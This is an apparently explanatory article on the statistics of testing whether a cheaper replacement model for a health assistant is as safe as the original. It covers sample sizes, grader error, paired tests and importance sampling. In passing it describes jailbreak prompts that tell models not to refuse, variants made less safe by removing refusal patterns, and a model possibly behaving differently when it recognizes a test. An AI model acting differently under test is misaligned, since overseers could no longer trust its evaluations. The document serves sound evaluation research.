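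Ten thousand conversations are too few to tell reliably whether the health assistant's replacement causes severe harm at a rate of 1 or 2 in 100,000. If the two rates are equally likely before testing, 10,000 conversations with no severe harm give a likelihood ratio of about 0.90 for the higher rate against the lower one. That reduces the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 47.5%. One severe harm in the 10,000 conversations would instead raise it to 64%.

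How strong the evidence should be depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as a needless delay. If the regulator starts with even odds that the model is unsafe, it needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01 to release it. Reaching that ratio takes 915 clean prompts when deciding between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, but about 460,000 clean conversations when deciding between rates of 2 and 1 in 100,000.

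These sample sizes determine what a developer can conclude if a test finds no harms, but even an acceptable model is unlikely to produce that result. A replacement with a severe-harm rate of 1 in 100,000 has about a 1% chance of completing 460,000 conversations without a severe harm. The chance is also about 1% for 915 prompts at a rate of 0.5%. Developers using these sample sizes will nearly always find some harms, so they should decide in advance how many are acceptable.

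Kaur also checked the sizes of eight widely used test suites against these formulas. None had 80% power to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Their power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench. Four of the eight suites were large enough to detect a fall from 8% to 4%.

The eight suites did better at putting an upper limit on a single model's harm rate. Seven had at least 299 prompts, enough that a model with a 1% harm rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing no harms. But a model with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would get through AdvBench without a harm 59.4% of the time, and one with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would get through even the largest suite 97.9% of the time. Kaur assumed these harm rates and didn't measure them. The suites also test different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests, used to see whether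 a model refuses too much, while SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The audit is therefore useful for judging the sizes of the suites but not for ranking their quality.

All of these calculations assume that the trials are roughly independent and that the harm rate is defined by one fixed grading method. The prompts must also resemble real use if the results are to apply to users. Kaur compared prompts from two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. A clean result on such prompts puts no limit on the harm rate among ordinary users unless other evidence links the two rates.

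Testing can be much more efficient if the tester adapts each prompt to the model's earlier answers. In one of Kaur's invented examples, such a campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign would then be as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, even five failed campaigns would be weaker evidence than the single failure in the first case. To know which case applies, the developer must try the campaign on a model known to be dangerous, and preferably on an acceptable one too.

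A campaign counts as one trial even if it contains a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the one before. Kaur leaves open whether adaptive testing could avoid the steep growth in sample size as harms become rarer, and warns that a model might behave differently when it recognizes a test. A skilled tester can show that the replacement model in the health assistant can miss a heart attack, but not how often it misses one when a frightened person describes the symptoms in their own words.

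### Prompts that repeat each other

A developer who needs 300,000 test conversations may be tempted to write 12,000 scenarios and have a program reword each of them 25 times. But versions of one scenario tend to pass or fail together, and the usual correction for this is the *design effect*,

*D* = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of versions per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between their outcomes. Dividing the number of conversations by *D* gives the effective sample size. If *ρ* is 0 the versions are as good as independent, and if it is 1 each scenario counts only once.

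With 25 versions and a correlation of only 0.1, *D* is 3.4. The developer's 300,000 conversations provide as much information as about 88,000 independent ones, so a clean result puts an upper limit of roughly 3.4 in 100,000 on the harm rate, instead of 1 in 100,000. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends modeling the clustering itself to calculate the final interval. The developer must also estimate *ρ*, but can't do so directly from a test that found no harms.

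The same correction applies when the developer asks one question several times. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so it may answer a prompt safely once and dangerously the next time. But failures tend to concentrate on particular prompts. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) took three answers to each prompt and found no failures for 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs. Three of the models failed in about 7% to 11% of their answers, and a fourth failed in 31.9%. If each model's failures had been spread randomly across its answers, fewer than 70% of the pairs would have had no failures.

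Repeated answers still help show how a model treats a particular prompt. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority verdict over 20 answers for 92.5% of prompts, and three answers raised this to 95%. If a clinician takes half an hour to write a realistic emergency, asking it ten times may be a sensible use of money. Ten answers to each of 10,000 emergencies give as much information as about 53,000 independent answers if the correlation between answers to the same emergency is 0.1, but only about 18,000 if it is 0.5.

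Published results often omit the information needed for this correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal for 4 of 328 harmful prompts. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that drew a bad response, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%, but they can't work out the share of responses that were bad, which matters more to users because they receive responses.

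### When the grader makes more mistakes than the model

The calculations so far assume that the grader flags every harmful answer and no harmless ones. A grader's *specificity* is the share of harmless answers that it passes, and its *sensitivity* is the share of harmful ones that it flags. Suppose the specificity is 99.9% and the replacement causes severe harm in 1 in 100,000 conversations. In a million conversations, the grader will flag about 1,000 harmless answers and at most 10 harmful ones.

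If the harm rate doubled, the total would rise from about 1,010 flags to 1,020. Chance alone typically moves a count of that size by about 32, so the increase could not be distinguished from chance. Detecting the doubling from flags alone would take about 126 million conversations per model, even if the grader caught every harm and had exactly the same error rate on both models' answers. The error rates may differ because the replacement words its answers differently. If the grader's specificity were 99.90% for one model and 99.91% for the other, the counts would differ by 100 flags per million conversations, ten times the change caused by the doubling.

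Assuming a specificity of 99.9% is also generous. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a GPT-5.4 grader judged whether comments from two reviewers of a scientific paper made the same criticism. Its estimated specificity was 96.8% and its estimated sensitivity was 87.1%. That task is quite different from recognizing dangerous medical advice, but at that specificity, a grader would raise 32,000 false flags in a million conversations.

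Social media companies face the same problem when they measure how often users see forbidden content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest makes daily estimates using a language model as the grader. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of all flags are false. Pinterest therefore tunes its grader mainly to avoid false flags, as long as it still catches enough real violations.

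When the false flags become too numerous, Pinterest can apply a standard correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (flag rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*),

where *f* is the share of harmless answers that the grader flags and *s* is its sensitivity. This removes the average error, but the developer has to know *f* very precisely. Suppose clinicians check 100,000 harmless answers and find that the grader flagged 100 of them. The 95% interval for *f* then runs from about 0.08% to 0.12%. After the correction, the estimated rate of severe harm could be anything from zero to about 20 in 100,000.

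Testing more conversations hardly narrows this range, because the uncertainty from the human-checked answers remains even with an unlimited test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that includes the uncertainty from both the test and the human-checked answers.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a ceiling on the harm rate. It converts that ceiling into one on the flag rate, then lowers it to allow for uncertainty about the grader's errors. This keeps the chance of approving an unsafe model low, but when harms are rare it also rejects nearly every model. With a ceiling of 2 in 100,000, a million test conversations and the 100,000 human-checked answers above, a model that never caused severe harm would pass only about 7% of the time. The method is better suited to common failures,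 and one of the paper's examples uses a ceiling of 25%.

Deliberately overestimating the grader's false flags is unsafe, because a developer who subtracts too many will underestimate the harm. Winkler and colleagues became interested in a similar problem when the newborn daughter of one of them tested positive for a rare genetic disorder, after about 13,000 other babies had correctly tested negative. The disorder affected about 1 baby in 250,000. Using the rule of three's upper limit as the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had it, while their best estimate gave 5.3%. The higher false-positive rate, though meant to be cautious, made it easier to dismiss a real illness.

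It is better to have clinicians read every flagged answer. At two minutes each, 1,010 flags take about 34 hours, compared with more than 33,000 hours for all million answers. If the clinicians judge correctly, only the real harms remain in the count. Similarly, when Pinterest's figures rise unexpectedly, experts review the flagged items that most influence the estimate before the company accepts the rise as real.

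Checking the flagged conversations doesn't reveal harms that the grader missed. If the grader catches a share *s* of all harms, the rule of three becomes 3/(*s* × *n*). At the GPT-5.4 grader's sensitivity of 87.1%, bounding the harm rate at 1 in 100,000 takes about 344,000 clean conversations instead of 300,000. This increase is modest, but some graders catch a far smaller share of harms.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. An automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, which by the rule of three would have put the upper limit on the failure rate at 3%. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in the same conversations. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the grading model noted a suspected fault in 125, but the check did not use these notes and covered only crashes and violations of a few fixed rules. Running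 more conversations through the same check would not have corrected this problem.

The developer can estimate sensitivity from the errors planted in the known-bad control, though these may be easier to spot than real ones. Reading a random sample of the unflagged answers is a useful check for common faults, but by the rule of three, checking for rare ones would again take a very large sample.

Testing on emergencies also reduces the share of the grader's flags that are false. Among 16,000 emergencies, a model that misses 2% produces about 320 dangerous answers, and a grader with 99.9% specificity adds about 16 false flags. The developer should measure the grader's specificity on emergencies too, because a grader that rarely errs on questions about vitamins may err much more often when the right advice is hard to judge.

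## Comparing the two models on the same test items

The developer can learn more from each test conversation by giving it to both models. Suppose the evaluated model and the replacement answer the same 2,000 prompts, each describing a possible emergency, and a grader marks every answer safe or unsafe. The table shows an invented result.

| | Replacement's answer safe | Replacement's answer unsafe |
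|---|---|---|
| Evaluated model's answer safe | 1,936 | 24 |
| Evaluated model's answer unsafe | 12 | 28 |

The evaluated model gave 40 unsafe answers (2.0%) and the replacement gave 52 (2.6%). If each model had answered a different set of 2,000 prompts, these totals would be weak evidence that the replacement is less safe. Two equally safe models would produce a gap at least this large, in this direction, about 10% of the time, partly because one set might contain harder emergencies. Giving both models the same prompts removes that difference in difficulty.

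The two models got the same result on 1,964 prompts. The difference between them comes entirely from the other 36, called *discordant items*, on which one model passed and the other failed. The replacement gave unsafe answers to 24 prompts that the original had answered safely, and safe answers to 12 that the original had answered unsafely, for a net increase of 12 unsafe answers.

With separate sets of *n* prompts, the variance of the measured difference is

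[*E*(1 − *E*) + *R*(1 − *R*)] / *n*,

where *E* and *R* are the two models' rates of unsafe answers. With shared prompts it is

[*d* − (*R* − *E*)²] / *n*,

where *d* is the discordance rate, the share of items that are discordant. In the example, the variances are about 0.045/*n* and 0.018/*n*, so sharing the prompts is worth as much as having two and a half times as many.

The gain is larger when the models tend to fail on the same items. The earlier estimate of 16,000 emergencies per model was for separate samples and a relative margin of 1.25. If each model misses 2% of emergencies and shares half of its misses with the other, about 8,000 emergencies answered by both models are enough for the same margin.

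### McNemar's test

In 1947 McNemar published a test that uses only the discordant items, those where the two results differ. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to check whether a cheaper version of a language model has become less accurate. The same method can check whether it has become less safe.

If the two models are equally safe, a discordant item is as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. Let *b* be the number of items that became unsafe and *c* the number that became safe. The one-sided p-value is the probability of at least *b* heads in *b* + *c* tosses:

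p = [C(*b* + *c*, *b*) + C(*b* + *c*, *b* + 1) + … + C(*b* + *c*, *b* + *c*)] / 2^(*b* + *c*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For 24 heads in 36 tosses, p is 0.033. The replacement is therefore detectably worse at the usual 5% level.

The developer has to choose the one-sided test before seeing the results. A two-sided test, which also counts the chance of an equally large improvement, gives a p-value of 0.065. With fewer than five discordant items, the one-sided p-value can't fall below 5%, even if the cheaper model does worse on all of them.

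Kübler and colleagues also give an approximate formula for the test's power:

power = 1 − Φ(1.645 − *δ* × √(*N*/*d*)),

where *N* is the number of items, *δ* is the true worsening and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. If the true values match the example, with a worsening of 0.6 percentage points and a discordance rate of 1.8%, then 2,000 prompts give a power of 64%. Reaching 80% takes about 3,100. For the same worsening, more discordance makes the test weaker, because the additional changes in both directions add noise. At a discordance rate of 7.2%, the power would be only 26%.

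The formula also implies that removing items on which the models agree does not reduce statistical power. Fewer items remain, but the difference between the models is proportionally larger among them. Kübler and colleagues tried to predict which items would stay the same by having the original model answer about 12,000 questions ten times each, with some randomness. They dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong, which made up nearly half of the set. The remaining questions included 86% of the items that changed in one compressed version of the model and 89% in another.

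This filter is a good way to make accuracy tests cheaper, but it is risky for safety. It would remove emergencies that the evaluated model always recognizes, including any that the replacement misses, which are the kind of failure the developer needs to find. The developer also can't use the remaining items to estimate how often the assistant causes harm in ordinary use.

### Whether changed answers show a worse model

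Kübler and colleagues ran several versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the same 25,282 questions. The table shows four of the comparisons with the original run. One version uses 8-bit numbers for attention (the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones) and for its cache of stored results.

| Version | Became wrong | Became right | Discordance rate | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
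| Same model, run again | 163 | 168 | 1.3% | 0.63 |
| 8-bit copy (FP8) | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | 0.60 |
| 8-bit attention and cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 12.6% | Below 0.00000000000001 |

Running the same uncompressed model on a different chip or with a different serving program changed some answers, with discordance rates of up to 2.8%. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so doing the arithmetic in a different order can change the rounding enough to change a token.

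These results are part of a dispute with Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues, whose 2024 paper *Accuracy is Not All You Need* found that compressed models could keep nearly the same accuracy while up to 13.6% of their answers changed. They took the changes as evidence that the models had diverged from the originals, and proposed measuring them alongside accuracy. Kübler and colleagues objected that some answers change even without compression, and that a high discordance rate does not show that a model is worse. For example, the FP8 copy and the version with 8-bit attention had nearly the same rate, but only the attention version lost accuracy. Kübler and colleagues also criticized dismissing accuracy losses of up to 2 points as negligible, since a loss of 0.79 points in their test was far too large to be due to chance.

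Kübler and colleagues are right about how to tell whether a model is worse, but the discordance rate also helps show whether the replacement behaves like the evaluated model. If the questions in the FP8 row had been emergencies, the total number of misses would have hardly changed, but 1,095 of them would have been new. Safeguards the developer had built around the old failures might not catch these new misses.

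A sensible compromise is to subtract the model's ordinary instability. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), Blagojevich and Sunderland report only the changes beyond those caused by restarting the model, changing the program that runs it or grouping requests differently. The assistant's developer can measure the instability to subtract by running the evaluated model twice on the same prompts.

Kübler and colleagues detected a loss as small as 0.3 points in a 70-billion-parameter Llama with 8-bit attention and cache. That result is less certain than those for the smaller model. Its p-value was 0.025, and they tested 13 compressed versions in all, so one such result could plausibly occur by chance.

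They also compared three ways to combine results from several sets of questions, which the developer could use for results in several languages. The pooled test adds up the discordant items from every set, and works best when the replacement is slightly worse everywhere. The max-drop test takes the language with the strongest sign of worsening and uses simulations to check how often chance alone would produce a sign that strong in any of the languages. It is better at catching a replacement that is worse only in one language, such as Bengali. Fisher's method combines the separate p-values and is a compromise between the two. Raising an alarm whenever any of the three gives a p-value below 5% can raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15%, so the developer should choose the rule in advance.

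### Testing for equivalence

A high p-value in McNemar's test doesn't show that two models are equivalent, since the test may have used too few items to detect a difference. To show equivalence within a margin *m*, the developer runs two one-sided tests. The first must reject the hypothesis that the replacement is worse by *m* or more, and the second that it is better by *m* or more. If each test uses a 5% error rate, both pass exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −*m* and *m*. A non-inferiority claim needs only the first of these tests.

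*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), a separate work from the rare-word study by Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, examined how well published evidence supports the claim that compressed models are equivalent to their originals. It used public records of models' answers to individual questions to make 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. The median discordance rate was 12.0%, about five times the median net difference in accuracy of 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons the two models had identical scores, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. The most extreme case was a test of 198 geography questions, where 34 answers became wrong and 34 became right.

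The factor of five depends partly on the size of the tests. With 198 questions and a discordance rate of 14%, chance alone typically moves the net difference by about 2.7 points. Larger tests would reduce that noise but leave the discordance rate about the same, so they could give a quite different factor.

Singh also had to discard 36 comparisons because the original and compressed models had answered entirely different questions. About 71% of the remaining comparisons showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points.

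The audit also covered 16 published claims, from research papers, model descriptions and software documentation, that compression had caused little or no loss. None of the 16 sources had stated a numerical margin in advance, and none had released item-level results for the tasks behind its claim. Five didn't report enough to assess. Ten of the other eleven had used enough questions for a 2-point margin, based on Singh's estimates of their discordance rates. The main problem was therefore the lack of a预set standard and of data that others could check, rather than small tests. Sixteen claims are too few to show how common this problem is, and Singh does not call any of them false.

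Singh recommends publishing the results for every item. A developer who tests dangerous requests may have good reason to withhold the answers, but could let an overseer read them privately and publish whether each model passed each numbered item, which is enough for anyone to run the paired test.

### How many items an equivalence test needs

Singh's main example compares two 4-bit copies of Qwen2.5-7B with each other rather than with the original model. One copy was made with GPTQ and the other with AWQ, both common quantization methods, and each solved about 74% of the same 1,000 school mathematics problems. Averaged over five pairs of copies, the GPTQ copy alone solved 9.12% of the problems and the AWQ copy alone solved 8.54%. Their accuracy differed by 0.58 points, but the discordance rate, which is the share of problems that only one copy solved, was 17.66%.

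To estimate how many items would establish equivalence, Singh uses

*n* = *d* × [(*z*₁ + *z*₂)/*m*]²,

which gives 2,730 items with a 2-point margin, *z*₁ = 1.645 for a 5% error rate and *z*₂ = 0.842 for 80% power.

That number is right for a single one-sided test, such as a test of non-inferiority, but it appears to be too small for equivalence. Suppose there is no true difference. With 2,730 items, each of the two one-sided tests fails 20% of the time. The measured difference can't be too high and too low at once, so the two failure rates add up to 40%, leaving only 60% power to show equivalence. For 80% power, each test may fail only 10% of the time, which raises *z*₂ to 1.282 and the number of items to about 3,780. Singh explains in the appendix why 1.645 is the right value for the error rate but doesn't make this adjustment for the power.

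The correction adds about 39% to every equivalence sample size in the audit. This barely changes the conclusions about published claims, because ten of the eleven assessable claims still have enough items at the discordance rates Singh considers typical. The exception is the claim in the paper that introduced GPTQ, which was tested on 1,838 items. Singh treated it as borderline, needing 1,364 to 4,328 items depending on the discordance rate. The correction raises the low end of that range to about 1,890, so the test was too small across the whole range, though only slightly at the low end.

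Both formulas assume the models are truly equal. If the replacement were 1 point worse, a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin would need about four times as many items, or nearly 11,000.

Both methods use a small sample of text to decide how to round the weights. Singh also found that changing only that sample reversed which method looked better in five of eight comparisons, so even a new copy made with the same program needs its own test.

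### Registering the detectable effect

The developer should also calculate before the test how small a worsening it could detect. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, propose that testers record this figure in advance, together with the number of items, the highest discordance rate they expect, the error rate and the power. For a two-sided test, the smallest effect that the test can reliably detect is at most

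(*z*₁ + *z*₂) × √(*d*/*n*),

with *z*₁ = 1.96 and *z*₂ = 0.842 for a 5% error rate and 80% power. With 500 items and a discordance rate of 10%, this is 4.0 percentage points. With 100 items it is 8.9.

Zhuang and colleagues illustrated the idea by comparing four models with their 4-bit copies on four benchmarks, using 500 items each time. The largest change in accuracy was a loss of 3.2 points. The test could reliably detect a loss of at least 4.0 points if the discordance rate was 10%, or at least 2.8 points if it was 5%. They acknowledge that they couldn't determine which side of the threshold the 3.2-point loss fell on, because they had not kept the results for individual items. A developer should therefore save those results from the start.

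For the health assistant, a test with 2,000 emergencies and an expected discordance rate of 2% has a detectable effect of about 0.9 percentage points. At 5,000 real emergencies a month, that is about 44 additional severe harms each month. The developer would therefore know before running the test that the test could easily miss a smaller increase. Even so, the developer shouldn't use the detectable effect as the margin.

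The developer should use the same instructions and grading rule for both models, because changing either can affect scores more than compression does. Zhuang and colleagues found that rewording the prompts changed accuracy on one benchmark by 2 to 10 points. In Singh's audit, a different rule for extracting the final answer from the same output raised a model's score from 23.2% to 56.6%.

### Worse, but within the margin

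In the 2,000-prompt example, the replacement's rate of unsafe answers was 0.6 points higher, with a 90% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 1.1 points. The whole interval is above zero and below the 2-point margin, so the replacement is detectably worse but still non-inferior, like the new drug in the FDA's hypothetical trial. The 95% interval that the developer promised to use is a little wider, but its upper end, about 1.2 points, is also below the margin.

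This happens in practice too. Singh's totals imply that 11 of the 1,707 comparisons showed both a significant difference and equivalence within 2 points, although some of those differences may have been improvements.

A margin of 2 percentage points is very generous here, so passing doesn't make the replacement acceptable. It allows missed emergencies to rise from 2% to nearly 4%, or from 100 severe harms a month to almost 200. The best estimate for the replacement is 130 a month, 1.3 times the evaluated model's rate. The 95% interval for that ratio extends to about 1.7, so the replacement fails the developer's relative margin of 1.25.

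The 28 prompts on which both models failed affect this ratio but not the difference. If both had failed on 388 prompts, the evaluated model would have given 400 unsafe answers and the replacement 412, a ratio of only 1.03. McNemar's test would give the same p-value in both cases. An overseer therefore can't judge whether the replacement meets a relative margin or a ceiling if the developer reports only the discordant items.

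### Reading the discordant items

Clinicians should read both models' answers to the 36 discordant prompts without knowing which model wrote each one. At two minutes an answer, this takes less than two and a half hours, compared with about 133 hours for all 4,000 answers.

A few grading errors can change the conclusion. If four of the 24 answers graded as having become unsafe were actually safe, the count would be 20 against 12 and the p-value would rise to 0.11. Few graders could make as few as four errors in 4,000 answers.

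Reading the discordant items also shows how serious the changes are. McNemar's test gives each of these items the same weight, but in one of the 24 that got worse, the cheaper model might tell a person having a stroke to go to bed, while some of the 12 improvements might only add a sentence about calling a doctor. The 24 may also have a common cause. If most of them are in Bengali, or are versions of the same three scenarios, the developer knows where to look next. Repeated scenarios also make the p-value too small, because the items are not independent.

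The developer can rerun the discordant prompts to see which changes persist. But the new results shouldn't replace the original counts, because the developer would have retested only the items that changed.

The grading program can also mislabel answers to items on which the models seem to agree. Kaya therefore labelled every pair of answers that the program had graded differently, along with random samples of the pairs it had graded the same. In the test that began each reply with a few words of compliance, the increase in harmful answers from 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B was 6.2 points by the program's labels and 19.4 by Kaya's, the latter with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Much of the disagreement involved answers that reached the length limit just as they began to comply. The interval is wide because each sampled pair represented many others, but the program missed a lot of harmful answers.

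### Paired tests of safety

Dutta, Kübler, Singh and Zhuang all measured accuracy on material such as mathematics problems and general-knowledge questions. Their methods also work for safety, but the numbers they found may not apply to it. For example, a discordance rate from a mathematics test is a poor guide to how often a health assistant's emergency advice will change.

Kaya tested small models and their quantized copies on the same harmful requests. In the test with compliant openings, 8-bit copies changed the grader's verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the changes in the two directions roughly cancelled out. At 4 bits, 68 of Qwen2.5-3B's replies became harmful and 33 became harmless. On a different set of 400 jailbreak prompts, 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B newly complied with 13 and stopped complying with 54. Pooling results across models can hide such effects. When Kaya combined the three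 models' results from the test with compliant openings, the counts were 138 against 112, and the difference was not significant.

A small loss of accuracy can come with a larger loss of safety. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) examined mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Developers can speed up these models by using fewer experts per token. The researchers sent 472 harmful requests to nine models before and after cutting the number of experts used per token by about a third. With a jailbreak that told the model not to refuse, harmful answers became significantly more common in three of the nine models. The increases were 18.4, 9.5 and 6.6 percentage points, while each model's accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam fell by less than 2 points. All three could therefore have passed an accuracy test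 with a 2-point margin.

These increases are too large to be ordinary instability. When the researchers reran unmodified models with the prompts in a different order, the net change never exceeded 2.75 points. Human graders put the largest increase at 13.6 points instead of 18.4, so the exact size depends on the grader. Two other models became safer.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues then tried using all the normal experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of each answer, and fewer after that. On 889 new requests, the increase in harmful answers was 0.6 to 2.6 points, compared with 5.8 to 21.4 points without this change. Two of the three models passed the non-inferiority test. The change kept at least 85% of the speed gain in their main tests, so a paired safety test may help a developer repair a cheaper model as well as reject it.

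Small paired tests can detect only large drops in safety. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) describes tracking each of 63 prompts, 19 of them direct harmful requests. For McNemar's one-sided test to give a significant result on those 19, at least five refusals would have to become harmful answers, a worsening of 26 percentage points, even with no changes the other way.

None of these experiments measured severe harm in ordinary conversations, and harms that occur once in 100,000 conversations are hard to test for even with pairing. A doubling is easiest to detect when the replacement fails on every prompt where the evaluated model fails and on just as many others. The discordance rate is then 1 in 100,000, and the developer would need about 670,000 conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of finding the five discordant items that McNemar's test requires. That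 is roughly a third of the 1.9 million needed without pairing, but still far more than clinicians could read.

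## Estimating harms too rare to appear in ordinary tests

Even with pairing, detecting a doubling of severe harm takes hundreds of thousands of conversations. A smaller test can work if dangerous answers are much more common in it than in real use and the developer then corrects for the difference. The developer can make them more common by altering the model that writes the answers or by choosing more dangerous situations. The developer can also leave both unchanged and extrapolate from the prompts that come closest to producing harm.

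### Sampling from a less safe variant

Suppose a user describes chest pain, and the model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of telling them to wait until morning. If the developer sends the user's message to the model 10,000 times, the expected number of dangerous answers is 0.1.

*Importance sampling* draws the answers from a different model. The developer alters a copy of the model so that it gives the dangerous advice 1 time in 100, collects answers from this variant, and gives each one a weight:

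*w* = (probability of this exact answer under the model) / (its probability under the variant).

The estimated harm rate is the total weight of the dangerous answers divided by the total number of answers. Ten thousand answers sampled from the variant include about 100 dangerous ones. If each is 1,000 times less likely under the model, its weight is 0.001, and the estimate is 100 × 0.001 / 10,000, or 1 in 100,000. The standard error is about 10% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 10 million answers to be as precise.

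Calculating the weights requires the probability of every token under both models, which a developer who rents a model may not be able to see. The variant must also have some chance of producing every dangerous answer that the model can produce, or the estimate will be too low.

The saving shrinks when the weights are uneven. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate into two parts. Divided by the square of the true rate, it is

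(1 − *r*)/(*r* × *N*) + *χ*²/(*r* × *N*),

where *N* is the number of draws and *r* is the share of the variant's answers that are dangerous. The term *χ*² measures unevenness. It is the variance of the dangerous answers' weights divided by the square of their average.

Suppose half of the model's dangerous answers blame indigestion and half blame anxiety, but 99% of the variant's dangerous answers blame indigestion and 1% blame anxiety. An indigestion answer then has a weight of about 0.0005 and an anxiety answer a weight of 0.05. This makes *χ*² about 24 and raises the standard error from 10% to 50%. The 10,000 draws then give the same precision as about 400,000 ordinary answers, instead of 10 million. Another common measure is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. With 99 indigestion answers and one anxiety answer, it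 is about 4.

The developer may not notice the problem. About 37% of such tests would contain no anxiety answer. In those tests, the estimate would be about 0.5 in 100,000, half the true rate, and the weights would look perfectly even. Yang and colleagues warn that developers can't tell from the observed weights whether the variant covers failures that have not yet appeared.

Weights are more likely to be uneven for long answers, because each weight is the product of the ratios for every token. If the two models' probabilities differ by 1% at each of 1,000 tokens, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 21,000. The best variant is therefore one that fails often but otherwise produces text much like the original's.

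### Experiments with less safe variants

Angell, Singhal and colleagues brought this method to realistic safety tests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They sent 313 harmful requests to five open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4. To make each variant, they compared the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, found a pattern linked to refusing, and partly removed it. They could also keep the weights more even by blending the variant's token probabilities with the original's, or by switching back to the original after the first few tokens.

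As a baseline, Angell and colleagues estimated the rate of harmful answers to each request from 10,000 ordinary samples. Importance sampling matched these estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. This saving is useful but far smaller than the thousandfold gain in the ideal example. The baseline is also too small to check estimates for much rarer harms. The researchers left requests out of the comparison if ordinary sampling had found no harmful answer, but a developer most needs the method for those requests.

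The health assistant needs a different kind of variant, because removing refusals would not make a model miss heart attacks. The closest experiment used 20 leading but harmless questions for each of two faults, flattering the user and inventing facts. The researchers found the pattern of activity that separated answers with the fault from answers without it, then strengthened that pattern. The assistant's developer could try the same with false reassurance, but would have to show that the variant reproduces the model's real mistakes.

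Yang and colleagues instead trained the variant's weights, and tested much rarer events. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. But each event was the appearance of a chosen token in the output, which is much easier to define than dangerous medical advice. Using single tokens also let them calculate the true probabilities independently. For the rarest events, 128 samples from GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, typically gave estimates within a factor of 16 of the true probability in 95% of repeated runs.

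Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use only the original model, not the variant. Their method starts generating many answers and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it groups the unfinished answers by signs of where they are heading, copies some from the rare groups and drops some from the common ones. It adjusts the answers' weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The estimate is correct on average however the answers are grouped, but poor grouping makes it vary widely between runs.

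They compared the two approaches on a tiny story-writing model that produced a toxic story about 1.2 times in 100,000. Averaged over 40 runs, the variant method's estimate was 35% too high, while the best version of the new method was 1% off. Single runs of that version varied so widely that it was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. The spread of the variant method's estimates implies that it was less efficient than ordinary sampling. On Llama-3.1-8B, the new method's average error was 14% to 26% across three kinds of harmful request, compared with 31% to 129% for the variant method. Those harms occurred in 0.25% to 4% of answers, so this part of the comparison is weak evidence of how the methods perform on much rarer ones.

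The variant method can also underestimate the rate of harm if the developer broadens the definition of harm after sampling. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after collecting the stories, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. The variant method, reusing the old samples, estimated only 12.1 in 100,000 because its variant had concentrated on the original kind of toxic story. Most versions of the new method stayed within about 2% of the true rate. If clinicians decide halfway through a test that a week's delay in treatment also counts as severe harm, the developer should build a new variant and draw new samples.

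*Logit path extrapolation*, another method from 2026, blends the model's scores for each possible next token with those of a less safe variant. The developer varies the original model's share of the blend and measures how often each blend complies with a harmful request. On a logarithmic scale, the rate falls roughly in a straight line as that share rises. If the rate is 10% at a share of 0.4, 1% at 0.6 and 0.1% at 0.8, extending the line gives an estimate of 0.01% for the original model alone.

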